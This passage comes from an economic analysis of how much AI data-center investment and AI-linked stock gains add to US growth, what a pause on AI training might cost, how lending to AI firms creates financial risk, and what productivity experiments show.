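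Economists who subtract imports still get different answers because they subtract different things. Millar, Giannoni and colleagues at Barclays (2025) estimated in *Overestimating the force* that computers, software and data centers contributed about 1.0 point to growth in the first half of 2025, and subtracted only 0.2 for imported content. Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted all imports of computers and parts. This reduced the contribution from more than 1 point to almost 0.3 in the first quarter, and left 0.6 and 0.2 in the next two. They describe this as around 20 percent of growth over the nine months, although their quarterly figures average nearer 15 percent. When they instead added up the output of technology industries, they got about 40 percent of growth in the first half. That measure is higher because it includes sales of computing services as well as data center construction,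 but it also includes a great deal of business unrelated to AI.

Subtracting all computer imports from AI investment also removes computers that households bought. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) tried to avoid this in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note. They counted investment in software, data centers, power facilities and computers, and weighted the trade figures by capital goods' share of total trade in capital and consumer goods. In the last quarter of 2025, these categories added about 0.75 percentage points to growth, or 0.14 after subtracting net imports, according to Axios. In the next quarter, the net contribution was 0.73 points, about a third of growth. The swing probably reflects the timing of shipments as well as the strength of the boom, so full-year figures deserve more weight than quarterly ones.

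Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, gave the lowest estimate, saying that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025. According to Gizmodo, he explained that much of the money pays for output that counts toward the GDP of Taiwan and South Korea instead. In September 2026, Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026) put the net contribution at about 0.1 percentage points. The research firm Capital Economics estimates 0.3 points for 2025 and about the same for 2026, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026). Edwards' *AI capex and the ‘wealth effect’ from tech stocks (like Nvidia)* (2026) reported that another firm, Pantheon Macroeconomics, credited AI capital spending with nearly a fifth of the 2.2 percent growth in the year to the end of 2025, which is about 0.4 points.

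| Estimate | Period | What counts as AI | Imports | Contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, in Lichtenberg | First half of 2025 | Information processing equipment, software | Not subtracted | 92% of growth |
| Barclays (Millar and colleagues) | First half of 2025 | Computers, software, data centers | Subtracted in part | 1.0 point before, 0.8 after |
| St. Louis Fed (Rubinton and Patro) | Probably first three quarters of 2025 | Information processing equipment, software, research, data centers | Not subtracted | 39% of growth |
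| Carpinelli and colleagues | First three quarters of 2025 | Information processing equipment, software | Subtracted | About 20% of growth |
| Hatzius, in Gizmodo | 2025 | AI investment | Subtracted | "Basically zero" |
| Capital Economics, in CBS News | 2025 | AI investment | Not specified | 0.3 point |
| Pantheon, in Edwards | Year to end of 2025 | AI capital spending | Not specified | Nearly 20% of growth |
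| Fed staff (Soto and colleagues) | Last quarter of 2025; first quarter of 2026 | Software, data centers, power, computers | Subtracted | 0.14 point; 0.73 point |
| ING (Knightley) | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Computers, software | Subtracted | 36% of growth |

Software probably explains much of the remaining gap between the estimates. Companies spend roughly three times as much on software as on computers, and American firms write most of it, so subtracting imports leaves most of that spending in. Nobody knows how much of it is AI. Knightley assumes that AI accounts for most of the increase in software spending, which helps push his figure above a third. Furman's worked example leaves software out and gives a figure of less than a tenth.

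### How large the spending is

The CBS News article also says Federal Reserve researchers estimated that spending on data centers, power facilities and related equipment "accounted for roughly 20% of U.S. gross domestic product" over the preceding year. That cannot be right, because all private fixed investment, including every new house, factory and truck, was 19 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, according to Richter (2026), in *Our Rate-Hike Economy*. Furman puts spending on data centers and all computers and communications equipment at about 2.5 percent of GDP, or $840 billion a year, while 20 percent would be about $6.7 trillion, eight times as much. The reporter almost certainly meant 20 percent of the growth in GDP, which is well within the range of the other estimates.

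Furman finds that the AI buildout has already surpassed the telecom and fiber boom of the late 1990s. It is slightly smaller than that decade's internet boom as a whole, according to Mint's *U.S. economy set to deliver remarkably resilient third quarter growth*, which reports that AI-related capital spending has risen by about 1.2 percent of GDP since early 2020, compared with about 1.5 percent over the same stretch of the 1990s.

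Capital Economics expects the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon and Microsoft that own most large data centers, to spend about $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. These totals don't match AI investment in American GDP because they include data centers in other countries and spending unrelated to AI. Soto and colleagues note that servers and networking gear made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, and much of the rest was for warehouses and delivery.

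### The stock market's share

AI also raises growth through the wealth effect, in which people spend more because their shares have gone up. Pantheon estimated that households' holdings of seven large technology stocks rose by $3.8 trillion in 2025 and that the resulting spending added 0.3 percentage points to growth, which brought AI's total to about a third. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics puts the effect at about 0.5 percentage points in 2026. Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) cites a larger estimate by Bigot and Espic, who attributed about half of the 2 percent rise in consumption in 2025 to growing wealth. They counted wealth of every kind, and AI did not create all of it. By Furman's count, seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American listed companies since the launch of ChatGPT.

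On these figures, the stock market has probably added at least as much to growth as data centers have. This strengthens the first premise of the boom claim. Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* estimates that the two channels together added more than a percentage point to growth. But because share prices depend on the earnings investors expect, opponents of a pause need to show that a halt to training would lower those expectations substantially, which can't be determined from data on investment and imports.

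The gains are also very uneven. The richest fifth of American households by income hold 72 percent of the country's wealth, and the bottom three-fifths hold 15 percent, according to the Federal Reserve data that Knightley cites.

### What the boom displaces

Spending on AI has risen sharply while much other investment has shrunk. Private investment excluding computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent, according to Furman. Adjusted for costs, nonresidential construction other than data centers and power fell by 13 percent in a year. Factory construction fell by 22 percent, and office and warehouse construction each fell by 13 percent. Housing investment has fallen in six of the last seven quarters, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026).

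Other investment fell by 0.7 percent of GDP, about twice the 0.3 percent that the buildout added in domestic production. If AI had caused the whole drop, the data centers would have lowered the country's total output, but other factors contributed. Factory building was bound to slow once companies had used up the subsidies of the 2022 CHIPS Act, which paid for new semiconductor plants. High mortgage rates have held back housing, and AI is only one reason rates are high.

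AI investment does displace some other economic activity, through interest rates, workers and prices. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, writes that most economists blame AI spending for the bulk of a one-point rise over the past year in the interest rate on ten-year government bonds. Baker isn't sure they are right and puts more weight on shortages. Businesses in several parts of the country cannot find construction workers, partly because the government has deported many of them. Memory chips have become scarce and expensive, and computer prices, which used to fall, rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found that prices of data center components and software rose enough to raise headline inflation.

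Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compares the AI investment boom to Dutch disease, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). The term describes how a natural gas boom in the Netherlands drew money and workers away from the rest of the economy. Slok argues that AI companies bid for capital, electricity and labor and keep spending whatever the interest rate, so higher rates hurt house building and car sales instead. In 2025 he had emphasized the boom's contribution to growth. Apollo's *Similar Contribution to GDP Growth From Consumer Spending and Data Center Investments* (2025) credited data centers with adding as much to US growth in the first half of that year as consumer spending did.

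Kathy Bostjancic, chief economist of the insurer Nationwide, doesn't see AI displacing other investment. She wrote in a note quoted by Mint that capital spending outside technology was strengthening too, despite higher borrowing costs. Furman's construction figures are evidence against this, at least for buildings. For equipment, Edwards (2026) reported in February, in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*, that Pantheon saw a "worryingly broad-based" decline outside AI. Opponents of a pause cite such figures to show how weak the economy would be without AI, but if AI is partly causing the weakness, some of that other investment would recover during a pause.

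### Jobs and labor's share of income

Building a data center takes many more people than running it. According to Carpinelli and colleagues, installing one modern rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million, including its share of the land, building and cooling. Running it costs about $0.2 million a year, including electricity and maintenance. A site with a thousand such racks would therefore cost $4.5 billion to build and some $200 million a year to run. If all the running costs went on staff at $100,000 each, the site would support 2,000 permanent jobs, which is a rough upper limit. If a tenth went on staff, there would be 200 jobs, or one for every $22 million invested. So the jobs that depend directly on the boom are mostly in construction, and they last only as long as companies keep starting new sites.

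Labor's share of income has fallen during the boom. Employee pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, the International Business Times reported in December. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, found no sign in profits that AI is moving income from workers to shareholders, because profits have fallen markedly since 2022 as a share of income in companies outside finance. Labor's share and the profit share can fall together because gross income also includes interest, taxes on production and the depreciation of equipment, which is fast for AI chips. The accounts do not show how much of the decline in labor's share is due to AI.

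### What a share of past growth cannot show

The cost of a pause depends partly on how much other activity would replace AI spending. Furman, who calculated the 92 percent figure, said that interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower without the boom. His rough guess was that growth elsewhere might have made up about half of what AI supplied. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute adds that some AI spending replaces other purchases of information technology. He estimated that AI capital spending contributed about 0.4 percentage points to growth in 2025.

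Counting only spending above its earlier trend, as Furman's worked example does, gives a better comparison. Using this method, Panday and Gruenwald of S&P Global estimated that American GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was about half a percent larger than it would have been if technology spending had grown as it did from 2011 to 2022. They still assumed that no other spending would have replaced the extra technology spending. How much would have replaced it depends on whether the economy has spare resources. In a slump, an electrician who loses a job at a data center may find no other work. But in the autumn of 2026 the Federal Reserve judged that the United States was at full employment with inflation above target, and other employers were short of electricians. Replacement takes time, and because the national accounts don't show how long, economists use simulations to estimate it.

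Growth shares also give a misleading idea of how long the boost can last, because spending has to keep rising to add to growth. If companies went on spending $840 billion a year, adjusted for inflation, they would keep building data centers and the builders would keep their jobs, but the contribution to growth would be zero. Millar and colleagues therefore predicted in 2025 that most of the boost was already over, since they expected the five largest spenders to reach only about $510 billion a year by 2027. Their spending forecast was far too low, as those companies are on course to pass that figure in 2026. But because growth depends on rising spending, AI's contribution will still shrink at some point, even without a pause.

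The import adjustment also applies when investment falls. If American companies bought $100 billion less computing equipment, 90 percent of which would have been imported, American output would fall by about $10 billion directly, and most of the remaining loss would fall on Taiwan, South Korea and Mexico. Those who cite total AI investment as the amount a pause would put at risk leave this out.

Finally, the accounts do not separate the training of new models from the use of existing ones. They record a data center the same way whichever it is for. Its customers' use of it makes a difference only later, as Carpinelli and colleagues explain. When OpenAI trains a model on rented machines, the rent can count as investment in research. When a person pays for a chatbot, the fee counts as consumption. When a car manufacturer buys the same service for its engineers, the fee counts as a cost of making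 cars and does not enter GDP separately. Only the first of these payments would stop at once under a pause on training, and other customers would probably rent the idle machines soon. At the start of 2026, Carpinelli and colleagues found that data centers were running close to full capacity and could not meet demand.

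## What economic models and markets suggest a slowdown would cost

Furman also tried to estimate what the American economy would look like today without the boom, which the accounts alone cannot show. He used FRB/US, the model the Federal Reserve's staff have relied on for forecasting and policy analysis since 1996. Its 284 equations cover households, companies, government, trade and financial markets, and about 60 of them are estimated from decades of data. An economist changes one thing, such as the price of oil, and solves the equations to see how spending, hiring and interest rates adjust.

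### The boom in the Federal Reserve's model

Furman's simulation had three steps:

1. He fed in the extra data center spending from his worked example, which starts in mid-2024, and again counted 75 percent of it as imports.
2. The simulated Federal Reserve follows a standard rule. It raises interest rates gradually when output climbs above what the economy can sustain or when inflation rises, and higher rates hold back housing and other spending that people finance by borrowing.
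3. In a further run he added the rise in AI-related share prices and the wealth effect that comes with it.

Data centers alone left GDP about 0.3 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than it would otherwise have been, and unemployment 0.1 percentage points lower. Including stock market gains raises the GDP effect to 0.6 percent and the reduction in unemployment to 0.3 points, so the gains added about as much to GDP as the data centers did. These effects built up over more than two years, so together they added roughly a quarter of a percentage point to annual GDP growth.

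In the model, rises and falls have effects of almost equal size. If the buildout ended and the gains in AI shares vanished, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts American growth of 2.3 percent for 2027, according to Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026), so the economy would still grow by about 1.8 percent. Furman calls this "nothing resembling a recession." A halt would also forgo any gains from a continued boom. If data center spending rose by another half a percent of GDP each year, GDP would be about 0.7 percent higher by the end of 2028, a gain equal to about four months of growth at the forecast rate.

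Furman warns that this is only one model, and that some of its assumptions may understate the harm of a halt. People in the simulation form their expectations from past patterns in the data, so nobody sells shares because a law has just passed. The model is also nearly symmetric, so there is no point at which frightened lenders stop lending altogether. Other assumptions may overstate the harm. Trade data suggest the import share may be above 75 percent, which would make the loss smaller. And with inflation above target, a drop in AI spending would replace some of the interest rate increases the Fed would otherwise need.

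### Milder and harsher scenarios

Capital Economics expects a similar loss. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reports that Neil Shearing, the firm's chief economist, compared the present boom with that of the late 1990s, when American factories made more of the equipment. His colleague Stephen Brown expects companies to finish the data centers they have started, even if they drop plans for new ones, as long as demand for AI services holds up, in which case the loss would arrive slowly. Shearing's comments and the IMF's trade figures both suggest that Taiwan and South Korea are most at risk, since they supply almost two-thirds of the extra trade in computing hardware.

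The IMF's scenarios have become harsher as the AI boom has grown. In January, the IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026) cited a scenario with a moderate fall in AI shares and tighter credit. By October, the IMF was considering a sharp fall in AI investment after disappointing profits or productivity, followed by a steep drop in asset prices, according to *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026). The Bank of England estimated in July how a sharp fall in AI shares would affect Britain, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026).

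| Estimate | What happens | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Furman | Buildout ends, AI share gains vanish | About 0.5 point of US growth in the first year, 0.25 in the second |
| Capital Economics, in EconoTimes | AI investment pulls back | About 0.3 point of US growth |
| IMF, January 2026 | Moderate fall in AI shares, tighter credit | 0.4% off global growth |
| IMF, October 2026 | Sharp fall in AI investment, steep fall in asset prices | US output down 1.8%, world output down 1.1%, by 2028 |
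| Bank of England, in LBC | Sharp fall in AI shares | Up to 2.2 points of UK GDP |

Even the IMF's October scenario would not necessarily cause an American recession. If the 1.8 percent loss were spread evenly over two years, growth would slow from 2.3 percent to about 1.4 percent. If it all came in one year, growth would be about 0.5 percent, and output might well shrink for a quarter or two.

Paul Krugman, a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote in *After the Bubble Bursts* that a burst AI bubble "will almost surely cause a recession," probably a deeper one than followed the dot-com boom, and that unemployment would stay high for years. Furman told him in a recorded conversation on November 12 that stock market busts alone rarely cause recessions, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*. Furman also thinks that even a 30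 percent fall in share prices combined with a complete stop to data center construction would not cause one, according to Sky News Arabia's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report.

The wealth effect depends on how much of their stock market gains people spend. Pantheon's estimate for 2025, in which a $3.8 trillion gain added 0.3 points to growth, implies that people spent a little over two cents of each dollar gained. At two cents, a $10 trillion fall in the value of households' shares would cut spending by $200 billion, or about 0.6 percent of GDP. Torsten Slok of Apollo wrote in August that the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, could drop by as much as 50 percent if AI spending does not pay off, and that investors would probably decide within six months whether it will (NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*). Consumers may react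 more strongly than they have in the past, because American households' holdings of shares have more than doubled relative to income since 2010, according to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks.

Past investment booms give Krugman some support. The canal boom of the 1830s, the British railway boom of the 1840s and the dot-com boom all ended in recessions, according to the BIS report described in Lichtenberg's *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report* (2026). But the dot-com recession was mild, partly because that boom relied less on debt, according to Planet Money's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026). Whether Furman or Krugman is right therefore depends largely on how much AI companies and their suppliers have borrowed, and from whom.

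### Who has lent the money

The largest technology companies paid for the early boom out of their profits. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, estimates that in 2026 their capital spending will exceed their operating cash flow for the first time (Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic likely to face a cash-flow wall in 2027*). The Bank of England expects the hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, about 8 percent of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings (Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026)).

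Some AI debt is hard to trace. Stefan Hepp, who teaches at Chicago Booth, describes one example in the school's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a separate company to borrow $35 billion for Anthropic's computing capacity. The company buys chips, leases them to Anthropic, and uses the lease payments to service the debt. If Anthropic stopped paying, the company would sell the chips, and Broadcom, which makes them, has promised to cover any shortfall. But if several labs stopped paying at once, used chips would flood the market just as Broadcom's own sales collapsed, weakening its guarantee when lenders most needed it.

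Hepp ran a stress test on this whole system, supposing that AI-linked shares lost $10 trillion to $14 trillion. He estimated that lenders would lose between $60 billion and $140 billion, or at most about 13 percent of the roughly $1.1 trillion in lending tied to AI infrastructure. Most of the losses would fall on private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, and therefore on the pension plans and endowments that invest in them. These funds rely less on short-term borrowing than banks did in 2008, so Hepp expects their losses to emerge gradually, through failed refinancings and write-downs, rather than in a sudden panic. Zhang Tao of the BIS, however, told the *South China Morning Post* that a correction could unfold much faster than past banking crises because hedge funds and private credit supply so much of the money.

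Van Nieuwerburgh's worst case is many times larger. He estimates that loan losses could reach $2 trillion if borrowing grows as he expects and the boom collapses after about two years, according to Sky News Arabia. CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says* reports that he expects the buildout to cost more than $10 trillion through 2032. In his later paper with Zijin Su, debt pays for nearly 60 percent of the expansion, according to Market Business News' *AI data center study traces how a missed payment can spread*. These figures imply about $1.7 trillion of new lending in two years, on top of the $1.1 trillion that Hepp counted. A $2 trillion loss would then be around 70 percent of the total lent. Lenders would have to recover very little from used chips and half-built sites, unless Van Nieuwerburgh includes debts that Hepp leaves out. The scenario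 is possible but extreme, and he gives no probability for it.

His work with Su is more useful for showing how losses spread. Separate data center projects often depend on the same few tenants, so one missed payment can hurt several lenders who thought their risks were independent. Removing these payment links among key firms from the researchers' model cut private losses by roughly 30 percent. They also found substantial equity cushions under existing loans, so shareholders would absorb losses before lenders, but the expansion they modeled relies more heavily on borrowing.

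Capital spending by the five largest technology companies rose from $155 billion in 2022 to a forecast $755 billion in 2026, and *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates that it will reach $1.09 trillion in 2027. The paper argues that these companies "risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow commensurately." Assuming that they invest until the last dollar only just breaks even, productivity in the AI sector would have to rise about 2.7-fold to justify the 2027 figure. This calculation shows what managers must believe to invest that much, but not whether they are right. The bankruptcy warning is also hard to reconcile with Hepp's finding that the largest companies' debts are still manageable. Bankruptcy is a more immediate danger for smaller firms such as CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing. In late July, weeks before any frontier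 lab proposed slowing down, prices for insurance against CoreWeave's default implied a roughly 50 percent chance that it would default within five years, according to IBTimes UK's *US Economy 'Would Be in a Recession' Without AI Data Centres*.

### Chip shares after September 12

The market fall that followed Amodei's first essay looks at first like direct evidence of what a slowdown would cost. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip makers, doubled between January and its June 22 peak, then fell, and was beginning to recover. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the argument over slowing down helped end the recovery and left the index 19 percent below its peak. Anthony Saglimbene, chief market strategist at the financial company Ameriprise, said that slower AI development would probably mean lower capital spending and would "reset the profit expectations for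 the entire ecosystem."

Investors had other reasons to sell. The interest rate on ten-year government bonds had recently passed 5 percent for the first time since 2007, which made the industry's borrowing more expensive. Cheap Chinese models were taking business from American ones, and states and towns were blocking data centers. The Nasdaq 100 had already fallen 11 percent between early June and late July. On September 12, the day the essay appeared, Altman told *Fortune* that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing, which Saglimbene called "the warning shot." The essay and Altman's announcement both came out on a Saturday, so nobody can separate their effects using Monday's prices.

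Even a clean event would be hard to interpret, because a price change reflects both how bad investors think a slowdown would be and how likely they think it is. If a slowdown would cut the value of chip makers by 30 percent and the essay raised its probability by five percentage points, their shares would fall by 1.5 percent. They would fall by the same amount if a slowdown would cut their value by 15 percent and the essay raised its probability by ten points. Trump rejected the idea within a day, so the probability may hardly have changed.

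AI shares fell further during the autumn for reasons that had little to do with a pause. In October the Greek news site Enikos attributed a drop in the Nasdaq to fears that AI companies could not service their debts, and Krugman put the fall in hyperscalers' shares at 27 percent from their peak, close to the 30 percent in Furman's thought experiment. The Bank of England judged in November that the trouble had so far spread little to other markets, but called the industry's financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" (The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026)). Since consumers react slowly to losses on shares, it is too early to call this a successful test.

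### What a pause on training would remove

In most of the scenarios above, AI earns too little, so companies stop building and share prices collapse. A pause on training would start differently because customers would still be paying for existing models. Data centers were running close to full capacity at the start of 2026, and Brown's condition for a gentle adjustment, firm demand for AI services, could hold throughout a pause. Furman's full reversal, which ends the entire buildout, is therefore close to an upper limit on the cost of a training pause, at least if lenders don't panic.

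Future revenue is more vulnerable to a pause. Van Nieuwerburgh lists "continued improvements in model capability" among the conditions that could make the buildout profitable, along with strong growth in applications and heavy use of the machines. He estimates that the industry needs about $3.7 trillion in annual revenue by 2032. To reach that, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of around $100 billion a year would have to grow by roughly 80 percent every year. If a pause cut one year's growth to 40 percent, revenue would have to grow by more than 90 percent in each of the remaining five years. Lenders who already doubt that revenue can grow by 80 percent a year would have good reason to refuse new loans.

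How much a pause would slow revenue depends on how many customers are waiting for better models. In the November conversation transcribed in *Bubbel Trubbel* (Krugman 2026), Furman compares AI models to cars that used to go 200 miles an hour and now go 1,000. He says racing drivers want the new one, but the old one is fine for most people. If he is right, a pause would do little harm to current sales.

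Share prices include the value of unlikely but enormous successes. Furman said in the same conversation that it doesn't take a high probability of "Anthropic taking over everything in the world" to justify the company's valuation. A 5 percent chance of becoming worth $20 trillion adds $1 trillion to a company's value. A law that halved that chance would cut the value by $500 billion, even if the company lost no customers. The wealth effect is therefore more exposed to a training pause than construction is, and it accounts for about half of what Furman found the boom had added.

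Suppose a pause wiped out all the gains in AI shares and half of the extra spending on data centers. The loss would be three-quarters of Furman's full reversal, or a little under 0.4 percentage points of growth in the first year. If the pause removed only a quarter of each, the loss would be about 0.1 points.

The technology analyst Benedict Evans, whom Planet Money cites, warns that AI companies are spending huge amounts to develop similar models, and that competition between them could leave little room for profit. A pause that covered every lab would help the companies' finances by suspending most of that spending. But it would also give weaker competitors time to catch up, which could push prices down further, so the net effect on profits is uncertain.

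Other measures would cost more. The Sanders and Casar bill could force companies to switch off models they now sell, which would reduce the revenue that services existing debts. The economics writer Noah Smith warned in Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* that data center moratoriums would cut off the main source of growth, put many Americans out of work and damage their retirement savings. New York had stopped new construction in July, and Texas followed. Smith supports long-run limits on the resources that go to AI but objects to imposing them on an already weak economy.

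### Too exposed to slow down

Smith's warning is one version of a broader argument that the economy now depends too heavily on AI for anyone to slow it safely. Jim Morrow, who runs the investment firm Callodine Capital Management, told Bloomberg that there are "just so many things to unravel if it starts." Van Nieuwerburgh told Columbia Business School that without data centers "we'd basically be in a recession right now." A reader asked the columnist Matthew Yglesias whether a slowdown would burst the AI bubble and leave politicians no choice but to keep racing.

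Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answered that subtracting data centers from GDP growth wrongly holds the rest of the economy fixed, because the workers and materials now used for AI "would not otherwise sit idle." Van Nieuwerburgh's remark has the same flaw if it rests on subtraction. In Furman's simulation, where interest rates and other spending adjust, most of the apparent contribution disappears. Yglesias's argument is weaker for a sudden stop, because other spending takes time to replace AI investment, and weaker still if defaults make banks and funds unwilling to lend to anyone.

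The boom may slow even without a pause. Capital Economics forecasts that AI investment will grow more slowly in 2027 and fall in 2028. According to Mint, Ohsung Kwon of Wells Fargo told clients that most investors now expect a meaningful slowdown in 2028. If these expectations are right, the economy would have borne much of the cost of a 2027 pause anyway, about a year later.

Waiting could increase the economy's exposure to a slowdown. Each year of building on borrowed money adds debts that would go bad in a bust, and Hepp expects potential losses to grow as lending expands. The argument that the economy is too exposed to slow down today will probably be stronger next year and keep getting stronger until the boom ends by itself. On this reasoning, the exposure is a reason to slow down early and gradually.

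That conclusion depends on how likely a bust is. Furman's full reversal would cost about 0.75 percent of GDP over two years, and the IMF's October scenario about 1.8 percent. If stopping now were certain to cause the smaller loss and prevent the larger one, it would cost less on average as long as the chance of the larger loss was above about 40 percent. But a pause might not prevent a later bust, because investors could pile in again once it ended. And if AI revenue grows fast enough to repay the loans, the exposure will shrink without any intervention. Furman is wary of predicting a bust. He called Tesla a bubble in 2017, and its shares have since risen about 2,000 percent.

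The US government may also be poorly placed to respond to a crash. Federal debt held by the public is above 100 percent of GDP, compared with about 35 percent before the 2008 financial crisis, and Krugman predicts that the White House and Congress would fail to agree on any stimulus if a bust came within two years. High debt and political deadlock would make a crash more costly whether or not a pause caused it.

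GDP estimates also leave out the lasting job losses that a recession could cause. Planet Money describes studies suggesting that companies often replace workers with machines during recessions. Furman said it "terrifies" him that in the next recession, companies might lay off workers because of AI and never rehire them. A pause on training would not remove this danger, because companies could make the cuts with the models they already have.

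## What experiments and company data show about productivity

The productivity claim depends on people producing more per hour when they use AI. Researchers have tested this by timing people on single tasks, tracking companies before and after they adopt AI, and looking for changes in national statistics. Large gains are common in the single-task studies but hard to find in the national statistics.

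### Timing people at work

AI usually raises workers' productivity by 20 to 60 percent in controlled studies and by 15 to 30 percent in most experiments at real workplaces, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Some of the highest figures come from artificial tasks. In a 2023 trial by Peng and colleagues, programmers with an AI assistant worked 56 percent faster, but the task was to write a very basic web server, and the AI's training data probably included many similar programs.

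*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, the evaluator that Amodei has suggested for checking labs. METR recruited 16 programmers who had spent an average of five years on their projects. They listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, which took about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. When allowed to use AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, an AI code editor, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still thought it had cut it by 20 percent.

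The slowdown applies to experts using early-2025 models on large, familiar projects with strict standards. Their mistake about their own speed matters more widely, because most surveys of AI's effects rely on people's beliefs about their own work.

METR (2026) repeated the trial from August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the ten programmers who had taken part before and 4 percent less for the 47 newcomers, though neither result rules out zero effect. By then many programmers disliked working without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of them said they had held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR therefore thinks the true gain is probably larger. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer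 productivity experiment*, reanalyzed the data and found an average speed-up of 6 percent, rising to 12 percent on tasks the programmers had expected AI to shorten considerably. This supports METR's suspicion, but 12 percent is still modest.

To avoid the problem, METR has begun to give everyone the same task. In its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. Those using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that users of the older Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The task suits AI unusually well, since anyone can immediately check whether a program runs faster. Because both groups used AI, the pilot does not measure the gain over working without it.

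In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) studied other office jobs. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers completed professional tasks with one of 13 language models, and each year of progress in the models cut the time the tasks took by 8 percent. The gains were significantly larger for analysis than for tasks that required the model to operate software tools, which is the work companies now want AI agents to do.

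Doctors spend much of their day typing notes. An AI scribe listens to the appointment and drafts the note. Rotenstein and colleagues studied 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health centers, 1,809 of whom adopted scribes. The adopters spent 13.4 fewer minutes on the electronic record system per eight hours of scheduled appointments, according to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*. They also saw about one extra patient every two weeks, only a small increase, according to *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*. The study was not randomized, so other differences between adopters and their colleagues may explain some of the effect. A separate randomized trial of two scribes, DAX and Nabla, found that both improved doctors' well-being.

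*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports on a customer service field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where AI seemed to do more for customers' experience than for whether the company resolved their problems.

The setting of a study strongly affects its result. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies of programmers from 2022 to 2025. The average gain was 0.33 standard deviations, enough to put a typical programmer with AI ahead of about 63 percent of those without it. The gain was 0.73 in laboratories, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two figures are not reliably different from zero. The average did not rise as models improved. However, most of the studies predate agents that can work alone for hours, and only three took place in companies.

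Some company trials found larger effects. Kommersant cites experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in which access to an AI assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26 percent. Becker and colleagues distrust such counts because people can split the same work into smaller tasks and appear to do more.

### From workers to companies

The best evidence on whether faster workers make a more productive company comes from software firms. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Because the firms adopted AI at different times, the paper compares the change at a firm that had just adopted it with the change over the same months at firms that had not.

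After firms adopted AI agents, lines of code rose by 30 percent and submissions of code for review by 23 percent. Chen and Stratton counted the tasks and whole projects the firms completed, and found only small increases that could be due to chance. Their estimates rule out a rise of more than 12 percent. Tasks did not become larger, so a shift toward harder work doesn't explain the result. They also found no significant change in employment.

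The extra code piled up at review, where other engineers check it before release. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that after agents arrived, submissions took 49 percent longer to become part of the product, and the share that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled. Firms responded by putting 14 percent more of their staff on reviewing. The study assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed alike, and a count of finished tasks misses improvements in quality. The study also ends in March 2026, so it offers little evidence on how firms use the strongest current agents.

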